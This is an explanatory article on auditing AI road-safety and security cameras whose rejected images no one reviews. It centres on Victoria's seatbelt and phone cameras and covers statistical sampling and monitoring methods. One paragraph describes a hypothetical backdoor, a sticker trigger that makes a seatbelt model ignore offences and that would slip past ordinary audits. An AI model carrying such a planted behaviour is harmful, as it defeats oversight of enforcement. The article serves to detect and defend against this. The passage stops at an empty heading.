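# Auditing AI vision systems whose images no person inspects

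## Vision systems whose images nobody looks at

Many cameras and scanners now produce more images than their owners could ever look at, so the owners use AI models to examine every image, pass the few that seem to matter to staff and drop the rest. Road-safety cameras work this way, as do many security cameras, wildlife cameras and factory inspection systems. In October 2026 the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning* reported that a trial of AI cameras in that part of England had captured almost 19,000 images in two weeks of drivers and passengers without seatbelts, or of drivers using phones. That figure excludes offenders the cameras missed, who are much harder to count.

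Auditors of a vision system want to know how often it errs, whether it has become worse since its last test, and whether anyone has tampered with it. They usually check by having a person look at the same images and comparing that person's answers with the system's. If nobody looks at the images, auditors have to find other evidence or arrange for someone to look at a small share of them.

### One image, from sensor to decision

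A perception pipeline leads from a sensor to an action through capture, preprocessing, one or more AI models, a threshold, and a decision to alert, act or discard. For example, the government of the Australian state of Victoria uses camera trailers to catch drivers who hold phones and people who do not wear seatbelts properly. According to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*, each trailer has two cameras and an infrared flash, and photographs the cabin of each passing car from the front and from above. These photographs are the raw input, the images before any model has interpreted them.

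In a typical pipeline, software then crops and resizes the photograph and adjusts its brightness to fit the model's input format. The model scores how likely the image is to show an offence. If the score is above a threshold, the image becomes an alarm, an input that the system flags for action or for human review. If the score is below the threshold, the image becomes a discarded input, which the system drops without human review. An audit has to cover the whole pipeline because errors can enter at every step. For example, a dirty lens or a crop that cuts off the driver's hands will make a model fail even if it did well on clean test files.

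To judge whether a decision was right, an auditor needs the ground truth, meaning what was really in the scene, established independently of the model under audit. An alarm is false if the scene contained no real target, and a discarded input is a miss if the scene contained one. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system flags. Predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Prevalence is the share of all inputs that contain a real target.

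Prevalence strongly affects how good a system looks. Suppose a camera flags 90 per cent of offenders and, wrongly, 5 per cent of everybody else. If 1,000 of every 100,000 drivers offend, it raises 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so its predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is about 15 per cent. If only 100 offend, the same camera raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, and its predictive value drops below 2 per cent.

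Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide. *Deep learning system powers traffic enforcement system* (Vision Systems Design, 2020) described a roadside device by Hazen.ai, a developer in Saudi Arabia. The device was then running in Egypt, with a stated accuracy of 95 per cent for seatbelts and 92 per cent for phones. In the company's internal tests, fewer than 1 per cent of images showed a violation. With so few violations, a device that never flagged anything would catch nobody and still be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

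### Why the images go unseen

Images stay unseen for different reasons, and the reason determines which audits are possible.

The simplest reason is lack of time. A similar camera programme in Queensland, another Australian state, made 208.4 million AI assessments in 2024 and sent 2.7 million of them to people, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). Viewing the other 205.7 million for five seconds each would take about 286,000 hours, or a year's work for some 170 people. But if the images still exist, an auditor can view a few thousand chosen at random.

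In other cases, a law, contract or promise forbids anyone to look at the images. For example, a maker of smart glasses may promise that no employee will view what the wearer sees. Hiring more reviewers does not help in these cases. An auditor needs either a way to compute measurements from the images without showing them to a person, or the consent of the people in them.

A third situation arises when the system deletes images. The Hazen.ai device transmitted only the images it had classified as violations and erased everything else, and the Victorian cameras likewise delete images in which the software finds no potential offence. If someone later suspects that the software missed violations, nobody can check the erased images. The audit therefore has to be arranged before the camera starts operating, with an instruction to keep some of the images it would otherwise erase.

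Real programmes often combine these obstacles. A road camera produces too many images to view, and the state also requires their deletion because they show the faces of people who have done nothing wrong. Which obstacle is binding still matters, because a limit on how long an agency may keep images can still allow an audit that a ban on viewing them would prevent.

### What an audit looks for

An ordinary error is a mistake a model makes on the kind of images it was built for, when nobody has interfered with it. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) reported several such errors from a pilot scheme in Athens in the spring of 2026. The cameras flagged empty front passenger seats for unfastened seatbelts, flagged drivers whose dark shirts blended into the belt strap, and mistook dark objects for phones.

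The Athens figures also show how much a predictive value depends on which citations are counted. According to leaked data, there were about 13,000 citations in two months, of which police had reviewed 5,500 and accepted 400. The headline approval rate of 3 per cent is the accepted citations as a share of all 13,000, most of which police had not yet reviewed. As a share of reviewed citations, it is 7 per cent. But 3,800 of the rejections concerned average-speed measurements, which Greek law did not provide for, and were unrelated to how the software interpreted images. Excluding them, the rate is roughly 24 per cent.

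Distribution shift is a change in the incoming images, or in what they mean, after the model was tested. The Hazen.ai engineers had to allow for the angle of the sun, glare, the shadows of buildings and regular heavy rain, any of which could require them to retune the model at a particular site. A model tested on dry, bright roads and then used through a wet winter may misread images in which drops on the windscreen break up the line of the seat belt or reflections hide the driver's lap. A change in the law can also cause distribution shift. If it becomes an offence to have a phone resting on the driver's knee, the same image that was correctly labelled legal must now be labelled a violation.

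A planted behaviour, or backdoor, is a response that someone has deliberately built into a model to appear only under chosen conditions. The condition or visual pattern that activates it is called the trigger. As a hypothetical example, someone with access to the training of a seatbelt model could teach it to find no offence whenever a small sticker of a certain design is in the corner of the windscreen. The model would work normally on every other car. It would do well in an audit that measured its error rate on ordinary traffic, because the sticker would probably never appear.

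Auditors need different kinds of evidence for ordinary errors, shifts and planted behaviours. Ordinary errors recur, so auditors can measure them with a large enough sample. A shift makes earlier measurements out of date, so auditors have to keep measuring. A planted behaviour may not show up in any sample of normal images, however large.

### The Victorian road cameras

*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*, published by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office on 10 June 2026, is the fullest public account of such a system. Victoria's programme began on 31 March 2023 with a three-month trial in which offenders received advisory letters, and fines began on 1 July. The state's Department of Justice and Community Safety is responsible for the programme. A contractor, Jenoptik Australia, operates the trailers, manages the AI and does most of the human checking. Victoria Police choose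 the sites and decide on the fines.

Between July 2023 and September 2025 the cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles. Of every 1,000, the AI passed 147 to human reviewers, and the system deleted the images of the other 853 without human review. The reviewers sent 7 to the police, who fined 6. The police issued 188,493 fines, about 45 per cent for mobile devices and 55 per cent for seatbelts.

A Jenoptik employee first checks each of the 147 images. A team leader then confirms that the camera session was valid, for example that the trailer stood in the right place. Two more employees examine the image independently and have to agree, and a team leader decides if they disagree. Staff can refer doubtful images to the police, who make the final decision in every case. Reviewers may also reject what the programme calls low-confidence images, in which a driver holds something that might be a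 phone. Jenoptik gave the auditors a picture of a wallet as an example. Jenoptik and the police meet to review the doubtful images and use the results to improve the procedure. An image that leads to a fine has therefore passed at least five human checks, but nobody checks the images that the AI rejects.

State regulations require the department and Jenoptik to delete an image that shows no offence within 24 hours if the AI rejected it, or within 30 days if a person rejected it later. Both organisations may keep images for up to six months if they need them for monitoring. This appears to allow the department to keep a sample of the images the AI rejected and have people check them, so the main obstacle to an audit in Victoria is automatic deletion, not a legal ban on checking.

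The department did check the AI, using a procedure for retrieving images from the cameras and reviewing them for accuracy. The Auditor-General's report gives no results from these reviews and does not specify whether the retrieved images included any that the AI had rejected, so the number of misses cannot be determined from the report. It does record that the department broke the retention rules while carrying out the checks. In 2025 the department held some of the images for more than six months, and its written procedure allowed it to keep images indefinitely if it was using them to improve the AI. The department explained that it had needed the images to answer an information request in another of the office's audits, on revenue from fines. The auditors replied that the department had not warned them of this consequence, and that they had seen no evidence that it had considered the regulation.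 The department has since deleted the images.

In other lapses, old images remained in the department's emails and files, and Jenoptik's backup system kept archived images for seven years until the company changed it in February 2026. The privacy rule conflicts with the need for evidence. To check the images a model rejected as showing no offence, an agency has to keep pictures of people, most of whom will have been innocent. Six months is a workable compromise, but only if someone plans the check and finishes it within that period.

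The department also had incomplete knowledge of how well its contractor, Jenoptik, was performing. It uses 21 performance indicators, eight of which measure the accuracy of the cameras, the AI and the human reviewers. For some indicators it samples Jenoptik's data itself, but for others it accepts Jenoptik's figures without verifying them. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office recommended that it stop relying on unverified figures, and the department accepted the recommendation.

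For a time, the department could not be certain which software was running. It employs an outside company to test changes to the AI, and in March 2024 it approved a change that Jenoptik tried on two cameras. The records stop in May 2024. The uncertainty ended in December 2025, when the department approved a new version and Jenoptik installed it on all the cameras. Accuracy measurements apply to a particular version of a model, so if anyone had published an error rate during those roughly 21 months, it would have been hard to tell which version it described.

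The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the process for verifying images and issuing fines was "working as intended". Its evidence supports that conclusion for the images that reach a person. The office says it reviewed documents, watched staff verify images at Jenoptik's premises, held interviews and attended demonstrations, over 11 months and at a cost of $780,000. It does not list any test of discarded images. The audit's main question was whether the programme makes roads safer, and it did not set out to measure a miss rate, so its conclusion does not establish that the AI works properly.

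### Why checking alarms cannot reveal misses

In the Victorian figures, about 4.6 million vehicles raised an alarm. Of these, 188,493 ended in a fine and about 4.4 million did not. The remaining 26.8 million vehicles, which were discarded, consist of misses and correct rejections, and no one can determine the proportions from the alarm record.

Let f be the share of vehicles that the AI flags, p the share of flagged vehicles that end in a fine, and m the share of discarded vehicles that hid an offence. If the reviewers let no real offence slip, then

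share of offences fined = (f × p) / (f × p + (1 − f) × m).

In Victoria, f is 0.147 and p is about 0.041, so their product is 0.006, or 6 fines per 1,000 vehicles. Both f and p come directly from the alarm record. The answer depends almost entirely on m, which does not come from that record.

| Offences among discarded vehicles | Misses | All offences | Share fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2,700 | about 191,000 | 99% |
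| 1 in 1,000 | about 26,800 | about 215,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | about 268,000 | about 457,000 | 41% |

Every row has the same 4.6 million alarms, each a flagged vehicle, and the same reviewer decisions and 188,493 fines. A second team could re-examine every alarm and find every decision correct without learning anything about which row describes Victoria's roads. In principle, m could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the share fined anywhere from 100 per cent down to 0.7 per cent.

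Some of that range is implausible, though this judgment rests on a guess about how good the software ought to be, and the point of an audit is to replace such guesses. At 1 in 100, a discarded vehicle would be about a quarter as likely to involve an offence as a flagged one was to end in a fine, which would be poor performance for an AI system. Reviewers also reject doubtful images, some of which must show real offences. The true share of offences fined is therefore probably somewhat lower than the formula gives, and the sensitivity of the AI alone somewhat higher than the share fined.

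Official statistics can hide the gap. The Victorian Government's *Driver compliance rates* calculates compliance by comparing the number of vehicles that pass a camera with the number of fines, so it counts drivers whose offences the system missed as compliant. On the Victorian totals, 0.6 per cent of vehicles broke the rules. If 1 in 100 of the vehicles whose images were discarded had also broken them, the real figure would be nearly 1.5 per cent. Queensland's auditors similarly reported 208.4 million assessments, 2.7 million human reviews, 137,000 potential offences and 114,000 fines under the heading of the programme's accuracy. These volumes give a predictive value of about 4 per cent, close to Victoria's, but they don't measure sensitivity. The Queensland Audit Office did note that the transport department compares the AI's results with human assessments in weekly audits, which could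 in principle cover rejected images, but it published no miss rate from them.

Trends in fines are as ambiguous as totals. In August 2025 the Premier of Victoria's *Victorians Buckle Up And Ditch Devices Behind The Wheel* (2025) announced that fines from the cameras had fallen by 36 per cent, from 29,832 in January to March 2024 to 19,063 in the same months of 2025, although the cameras had run for longer and assessed more cars. The government took this as a sign of better driving. Driving may well have improved, but if drivers had not changed at all, a fall in the share of offences caught from 90 per cent to about 58 per cent would have produced the same drop in fines on the same traffic. The two periods lie on either side of May 2024, when the department's records of its software change stop, but nobody has shown that a software change caused the fall. The surveys that the state auditors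 cite don't show better driving. The share of people who admitted to using a phone at the wheel was 52 per cent in both 2022 and 2024, and the share of drivers who admitted to wearing a seatbelt improperly rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per cent. But the surveys count people who admit to a habit, while the cameras count vehicles on the road, so their results could differ even if both were right.

Complaints do not reveal all of the system's errors either. In the Athens pilot, drivers contested 420 of the 2,453 fines that the Greek authorities confirmed, and won 52 cases. Carscoops reported that the government cited the low number as proof of reliability. But while drivers have good reason to contest a fine for an empty seat, they have no reason to report a phone that the camera missed.

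Vision Systems Design reported in 2020 that false positives always come to light because officers must review each flagged image before they issue a citation, while false negatives are harder to detect because the device deletes the images it does not flag. Hazen.ai monitored its devices for a sudden jump in violations, or for a long period without any where they were normally common. This will catch a camera that has failed outright, but not one that has missed a third of offenders every day since its installation, because the rate of violations it flags stays steady.

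Medicine has known this problem for decades as verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors perform that test only on people whose first result was positive, they will overestimate sensitivity, because the false negatives are never counted. The standard example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Statisticians have devised corrections that extrapolate from the patients with negative results who did receive the definitive test, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that these break down when there are few false negatives. The corrections cannot work for a camera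 that deletes every image it rejects, because there are no rejected images to extrapolate from.

Learning theorists study the same problem as "apple tasting", named after a taster who finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) defines a setting in which a learner labels each example 1 or 0 and sees the true answer only after predicting 1. The paper proves that this restriction can increase the number of mistakes even when some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly. With full feedback, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. With one-sided feedback, there is also an intermediate class of problems, in which expected mistakes grow with the square root of T even though they would stay below a fixed limit with full feedback. *Self-Directed Apple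 Tasting* (2026) examines a variant in which the learner chooses the order of the examples, but the difficulty remains because a prediction of 0 still brings no feedback.

The result matters to any operator who hopes that a camera will improve by itself as reviewers correct it. Reviewers correct only alarms, so a model retrained on their corrections will learn to stop mistaking wallets for phones but will learn nothing from the phones it missed. It may even miss more of them if it becomes more cautious about flagging dark objects in general. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) summarises a remedy proposed by David Helmbold and his colleagues, who first described apple tasting. The remedy is to turn some negative predictions into positive ones at random, with a probability that declines over time. For a road camera, that means sending a human reviewer a few randomly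 chosen images that it would have deleted, as though the AI had flagged them.

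## Checking a random sample of the unseen images

If an operator saves a random sample of the discarded images for people to check, a few thousand can represent many millions, and an auditor can calculate the likely error in the result.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The perception pipeline selects the sample after the model decides to discard an image and before the system deletes it. For each discarded image, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a fixed limit, such as 0.001, the software copies the image to a separate store that only the auditor can open. The copy should be the raw input, because a reviewer who sees only the cropped version cannot notice a bad crop. The software also records the site, the time, the model's version and score, and the image's probability of selection. It counts every discarded image so that the auditor can later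 use the sample to estimate totals for all of them.

Reviewers then label each image without seeing the model's answer. If they know that the AI rejected every image, they will expect to find no targets, so the auditor should mix in some images that the AI flagged. The share of sampled discards in which reviewers find a real target is an estimate of m, the miss rate among discarded inputs. The operator then deletes the images and keeps only the labels, counts and probabilities.

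In Victoria, all of this would have to happen within the six-month limit on keeping images. The department would mainly need to add two things to the checking procedure that the Victorian Auditor-General's Office described: random selection from the discarded images and a firm deletion date.

### What a clean sample proves

If the miss rate is m and the auditor checks n images at random, the number of misses found, k, follows the binomial distribution:

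probability of k misses = (n choose k) × m^k × (1 − m)^(n − k).

The exact 95 per cent interval comes from this formula. Its lower limit is the miss rate at which the auditor would have had a 2.5 per cent chance of finding k or more misses, and its upper limit is the miss rate at which the auditor would have had a 2.5 per cent chance of finding k or fewer.

If the reviewers find no misses, the lower limit is zero, and the auditor can put the whole 5 per cent on the upper side. The upper limit is then the value of m for which (1 − m)^n = 0.05. When m is small, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never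 happens. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

The cameras in Victoria discarded the images of about 26.8 million vehicles in 27 months. Counting one image per vehicle, samples of different sizes would have supported these conclusions:

| Images checked | Misses found | Misses among all 26.8 million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 27,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5,500 to 78,000 |
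| 30,000 | 0 | 0 to 2,700 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 18,000 to 38,000 |

With a clean sample of 3,000, there could therefore still be one missed offence for every seven fines that police issued in the same period. With a clean sample of 30,000, there could be one for every 70. One person could view 30,000 images in about 42 hours at five seconds an image, which is very little work for a state-wide programme.

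Random sampling works less well when the target is very rare. Suppose an AI system checks security camera images for guns, and 1 image in 100,000 contains one. Even if the system missed every gun, a random sample of 30,000 discarded images would have a 74 per cent chance of containing no guns. The auditor would need to sample about 300,000 images to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missed gun.

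### Putting the labels where misses are likely

Most models give each image a score, and misses tend to be more common just below the threshold. An auditor can divide the discarded images into groups by score, called strata, and label a chosen number from each. The estimate is then

m = W₁ × k₁/n₁ + W₂ × k₂/n₂ + …,

where W is a stratum's share of all discarded images, n the number labelled in it and k the number of misses found.

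Suppose that 2 per cent of the Victorian discards scored just below the threshold and that 4 per cent of these contained an offence, compared with 1 in 5,000 of the rest. There would be about 26,700 misses in total, or 1 in 1,000 discards. An auditor who can have 3,000 images labelled could choose them in several ways. The standard error in the last column is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

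| Design | Labels near the threshold | Labels elsewhere | Standard error (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 60 | about 2,940 | 15,400 |
| Strata, labels in proportion to size | 60 | 2,940 | 15,200 |
| Strata, more labels near the threshold | 600 | 2,400 | 8,700 |

Dividing the images into strata hardly helps unless more of the labels go to images near the threshold. A uniform sample would need about 9,400 images to achieve the same gain.

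But the extra precision applies to mistakes that the model nearly got right. The 2,400 labels elsewhere would include no misses about 62 per cent of the time, and by the rule of three, finding none would still allow for up to about 33,000 misses, more than the total in the example. Moving labels to the threshold weakens an audit meant to catch images that the model confidently rejects, which may include images with a trigger.

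Instead of fixing a number for each stratum, the software can give every image its own probability of selection, π, which rises with the model's score. To undo the distortion, the auditor weights each miss by the inverse of its probability:

estimated number of misses = sum of 1/π over the misses found.

A miss that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 misses in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased as long as every discarded image has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. This method suits cameras that delete images quickly, because the software can decide whether to select each image as it arrives. However, a single miss with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection adds 100,000 to the estimated total, so the auditor should set a minimum selection probability.

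Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) of Amazon, in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined strata with inverse-probability weights. In theory, strata whose results vary more should get more labels, but they consider this generally infeasible because an auditor would need many labels just to learn the variances. They instead allocate labels in proportion to the size of each stratum and use unequal probabilities within it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that their classifier read with 99 per cent accuracy, 100 labels chosen this way reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about nine compared with 100 labels chosen uniformly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the classifier labelled with 81 per cent accuracy, the method reduced the error by a factor of only 1.7 with 200 labels.

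Most of the gain on the digits came from the weights, since strata alone did no better than uniform sampling. But on a set of breast cancer records, where the scores predicted the errors poorly, weighting alone did slightly worse than uniform sampling. The rarest errors in these experiments affected 0.44 per cent of cases, more than four times the miss rate in the Victorian example, so a road-camera operator should test the method on its own images before relying on it.

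A search for suspicious images can find misses, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are unless each image's chance of being selected is known. In a 2026 essay for Vital City, the developers of a tool for auditing New York police wrote that the department's court-appointed monitor can review only a couple of thousand of nearly five million body-camera videos a year. Their models use transcripts to estimate which encounters officers have failed to record as stops. The developers propose sending reviewers the 1 per cent of videos with the highest scores, while keeping random audits to establish how common the problem is.

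### Active testing

Active testing chooses images one at a time, using the labels collected so far to decide which image to label next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that simply picking the images about which a model is least certain will usually overestimate its errors, because uncertain images are harder than average. They correct for this with weights. If an auditor labels n images from a pool of N, the estimated error rate is

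(1/n) × sum of v_j × L_j,

where L_j is 1 if the j-th labelled image is a miss and 0 if it is not, and

v_j = 1 + (N − n)/(N − j) × (1/((N − j + 1) × q_j) − 1).

Here q_j is the probability that the auditor would pick that image from those still unlabelled. If all the unlabelled images were equally likely to be picked, q_j is 1/(N − j + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. An image with twice that probability gets a weight of about a half when the pool is much larger than the sample.

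Ideally, the auditor would choose images in proportion to their expected error, which for a discarded image is the probability that it contains a target. Nobody knows that probability, so the auditor has to estimate it with a model called a surrogate. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the audited model as its own surrogate, because the two sets of predictions would always match, unless computing power is limited and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. They prefer a different type of model or a group of models, retrained as labels come in.

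The images have to remain available while people label them, which conflicts with rapid deletion. An operator could avoid this conflict by first saving a large uniform sample, say 300,000 images, and then using active testing within it. The auditor would have to add the sampling error from drawing the uniform sample to the sampling error from active testing.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second model can also label images itself. In prediction-powered inference, a model labels a very large number of images and people label a small random sample, which shows how far the model's answers are biased. For a miss rate, the estimate of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, is

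m = (average of f over N unlabelled images) − (average of f − y over n labelled images),

where f is the second model's answer and y the human one, each 1 for an offence and 0 for none. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × √(var(f − y)/n + var(f)/N) on either side. With human labels alone it would extend 1.96 × √(var(y)/n). Since N is very large, the method helps when the differences between model and human vary less than the human labels do.

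The audited model's outputs are useless for this purpose because it labels every discarded image "no offence", so f is always 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary human sample. The operator needs another model, perhaps one that is too slow to run at the roadside, and has to run it before the images are discarded.

The second model must very rarely flag clean images. Suppose 1 discarded image in 1,000 shows an offence and the model finds 80 per cent of these. If it wrongly flags 1 clean image in 10,000, the variance falls to about 30 per cent of its value with human labels alone, the same reduction the auditor would get from more than tripling the number of human labels. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100, the variance is about ten times larger than with human labels alone.

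*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ, which determines how much the estimate relies on the model. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses, the estimate is

m = λ × (average of f over unlabelled images) + (average of y − λf over labelled images).

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even if the model is biased. In the example with one false alarm per 100 clean images, the best λ is about 0.07, which reduces the variance by only 6 per cent. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) similarly finds that if the cheap rater is too inaccurate, the best way to spend a budget is to buy the expensive label for every example.

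The formula can also give far too narrow an interval when misses are rare. In the more favourable example, the second model and the human reviewers disagree about 3 images in 10,000, so a labelled sample of 3,000 would contain no disagreement about 41 per cent of the time. The formula would then estimate the variance of f − y as zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that do not depend on large-sample approximations, and an auditor of rare events should use those. The basic method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, so an auditor cannot use labels from summer to correct a model's answers in winter.

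### How a sample can mislead

Video frames from the same clip can provide much less information than the same number of independent images, because a car stays in view for many frames and a model that misses a phone in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of frames in each clip and ρ is the correlation between them. For 100 clips of 30 frames with a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is about 27, so the 3,000 frames provide only as much information as about 111 independent images. If no misses are found, the bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 37 instead of 1 in 1,000.

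Auditors can avoid the clustering by sampling vehicles, visits or events and counting one decision for each. Drawing single frames at random from the whole archive also avoids it, but counts slow cars more often than fast ones. If the auditor can only get images from some camera sessions, it is best to take a few images from each of many sessions and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between sessions.

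Reviewers can also cause large errors if they make mistakes more often than the target occurs. Suppose 1 discarded image in 10,000 hides an offence, and reviewers wrongly see an offence in 1 clean image in 1,000. In a sample of 30,000 they will report about 3 real misses and 30 imaginary ones. If s is the share of real offences that reviewers recognise and e the share of clean images in which they wrongly see one, the reported rate r is m × s + (1 − m) × e, so

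m = (r − e)/(s − e).

This correction is right on average, but here it subtracts 30 from 33, and chance alone typically moves the 33 up or down by five or six. It is better to reduce the false reports first, by having two more people independently judge each image in which a reviewer saw an offence. This adds only a few dozen checks, of a kind Victoria already makes on flagged images. Some false reports will survive, because a wallet that looks like a phone to one person may look like one to everyone.

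Offences that reviewers overlook are harder to deal with, since nobody looks again at an image that a reviewer has passed as clean. To estimate s, the share of offences that reviewers recognise, the auditor can mix confirmed offences into the batch. The bound from a clean sample then becomes 3/(s × n). If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of offences, the bound for Victoria from a clean sample of 3,000 is about 33,500 misses. This may be too low, because the confirmed offences are ones that the AI caught, and they may be easier to see than the ones it missed.

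The auditor should choose the sample, because an operator that chooses it can make its system look better than it is, perhaps unintentionally, for example by leaving out a site with a faulty camera. At the end of each hour, the operator could send the auditor a list of all discarded images with a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would then draw random numbers to select images from the list and request them. The operator could not have treated those images differently, and could not replace them without changing the fingerprints. The auditor should also compare the length of the list with an independent traffic count, and treat any image that the operator fails to produce as a miss. If 30 of 3,000 sampled images are missing, the upper limit on the miss rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the limit when the operator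 produces all 3,000 and none is a miss.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of error. If an auditor publishes a separate 95 per cent interval every month for 27 months, each from a fresh sample, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value can be as high as 75 per cent. An auditor who keeps adding images to one sample and stops when the result looks good also has more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the planned reports. With 27 reports, the upper bound from a clean sample of n images rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, so with 30,000 clean images the bound on misses in Victoria is about 5,600 instead of 2,700.

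If nobody knows in advance how many looks there will be, the auditor can use a method based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and sets a limit τ that the miss rate should not exceed. After each label, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(y − τ), where y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a clean image, and λ is now the size of the bet. With τ at 1 in 1,000 and λ = 1, each miss almost doubles the stake and each clean image reduces it by 0.1 per cent. If the true miss rate is no higher than τ, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. The auditor can also bet in the opposite direction against every possible miss rate. The highest rate that these bets have not ruled out is an upper confidence bound that is valid at every moment.

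This version responds slowly if a model fails after a long good period, because the stake has shrunk by then. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) analyses detectors that avoid this delay, including one that resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Resetting the stake weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If the alarm sounds when the stake reaches A, the chance of a false alarm within the first t images is at most t/A, so a long-running monitor needs a high threshold.

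### When fresh labels are worth their cost

An operator that labels a constant trickle of images pays for many labels that only confirm that nothing has changed. Cao examined whether it could buy them at better times. If a monitor decides when to buy labels using only its earlier labels, and labels a share b of images in normal conditions, the worst-case delay before it detects a harmful change is at least about

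(log A)/h + 1/b images.

Here h is the average evidence each label provides that the error rate has passed the limit. The 1/b term is the wait for the next label after the change. If a monitor labels 1 image in 100 and the change comes just after a label, the next 99 images go unlabeled and provide no evidence of the change.

On busy roads, the wait for a new label matters little. Victoria's cameras discarded about 33,000 vehicles a day, so an auditor who sampled 1 in 900 would get a label every 40 minutes on average. But if the miss rate doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the bet described above would need roughly 8,000 labels to turn a stake of 1 into 20, which would take about seven months at 36 labels a day. An operator would have to collect many more labels at the right moment to notice such a change quickly.

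The images can indicate when that moment has come, as the software already processes all of them. In Cao's proposed system, a change in the inputs starts intensive labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. The labels are needed because similar shifts in the inputs can improve or worsen a model's accuracy. An income-prediction model trained on Californian census data had an error rate of 17.1 per cent at home, 14.9 per cent in Washington, DC, and 27.8 per cent in South Dakota, though the average inputs in both places differed from California's by comparable amounts. In tests on two prediction tasks with this kind of data, the best monitors that relied on past labels alone took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect harmful shifts as the one that tracked the inputs.

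The input-watching monitor did very badly when the error rate rose but the inputs stayed the same. On the travel-time prediction task, with labels for 0.2 per cent of cases, it failed to raise an alarm within 200,000 cases in all 500 runs. The monitor that used past labels failed in 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two failed in 49. The input-watching monitor also requested labels unnecessarily after harmless shifts. In Washington, where the model had become more accurate, it requested more than 99.7 per cent of all labels. Cao did not test images, but a road camera's monitor could respond the same way on the first wet day of autumn, increasing the auditor's load from 36 images a day to as many as 33,000, or about 45 hours of viewing. The operator should therefore set a daily limit and keep checking a small random sample in all weather.

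Expensive labels can also slow a system's recovery. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) tested an automatic controller on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. When labels became ten times as expensive, the controller requested fewer audits and relied more on recalibration and a cautious fallback mode. It detected changes almost as quickly as before but took about a fifth longer to recover from them.

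A label is worth buying only if it could change a decision. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to choosing between ways of adapting an image classifier to new conditions. Its system stops requesting labels when the remaining ones could not change the choice, or when the possible gain in accuracy is smaller than the cost of another label. On a benchmark of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, the system reached 79.3 per cent accuracy with about 612 labels, while a comparable method reached 79.2 per cent with 7,065. On a harder version with 100 categories, it saved 94.6 per cent of the labels. Similarly, a road authority could decide in advance to retune its model if the miss rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, and end each round of labelling as soon as a sequential bound shows whether the rate is above or below that limit.

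The saving depends on labelling a representative set of images. Zhang and colleagues show that if the selection of images favours the worse of two options strongly enough to make it look better, every additional label makes the wrong choice more likely.

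## Sending known test cases through the live system

A random sample of discarded images may contain no examples of a very rare target, but an auditor can supply some. A seeded case is a test input with a known answer that the auditor sends through the live system. To test a gun detector, for example, the auditor could have actors carry replica guns past the cameras at recorded times and compare those times with the system's alarms. If the system raised an alarm on 270 of 300 passes, its sensitivity to these cases was 90 per cent. The log of passes provides the ground truth, so the auditor doesn't need to look at anyone else's image.

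The auditor can then estimate how many real targets the system missed. If reviewers have confirmed A alarms and the sensitivity is s,

number of misses = A × (1 − s)/s.

For Victoria's 188,493 fines, a sensitivity of 90 per cent would imply about 21,000 missed offences, and 80 per cent about 47,000. This sensitivity has to cover the human reviewers as well as the AI. To measure it, an auditor could, with police permission, send drivers holding dummy phones past the camera trailers and cancel any resulting fines. The estimate is only right if the system is as likely to detect these staged offences as real ones.

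### Volunteers in the crowd

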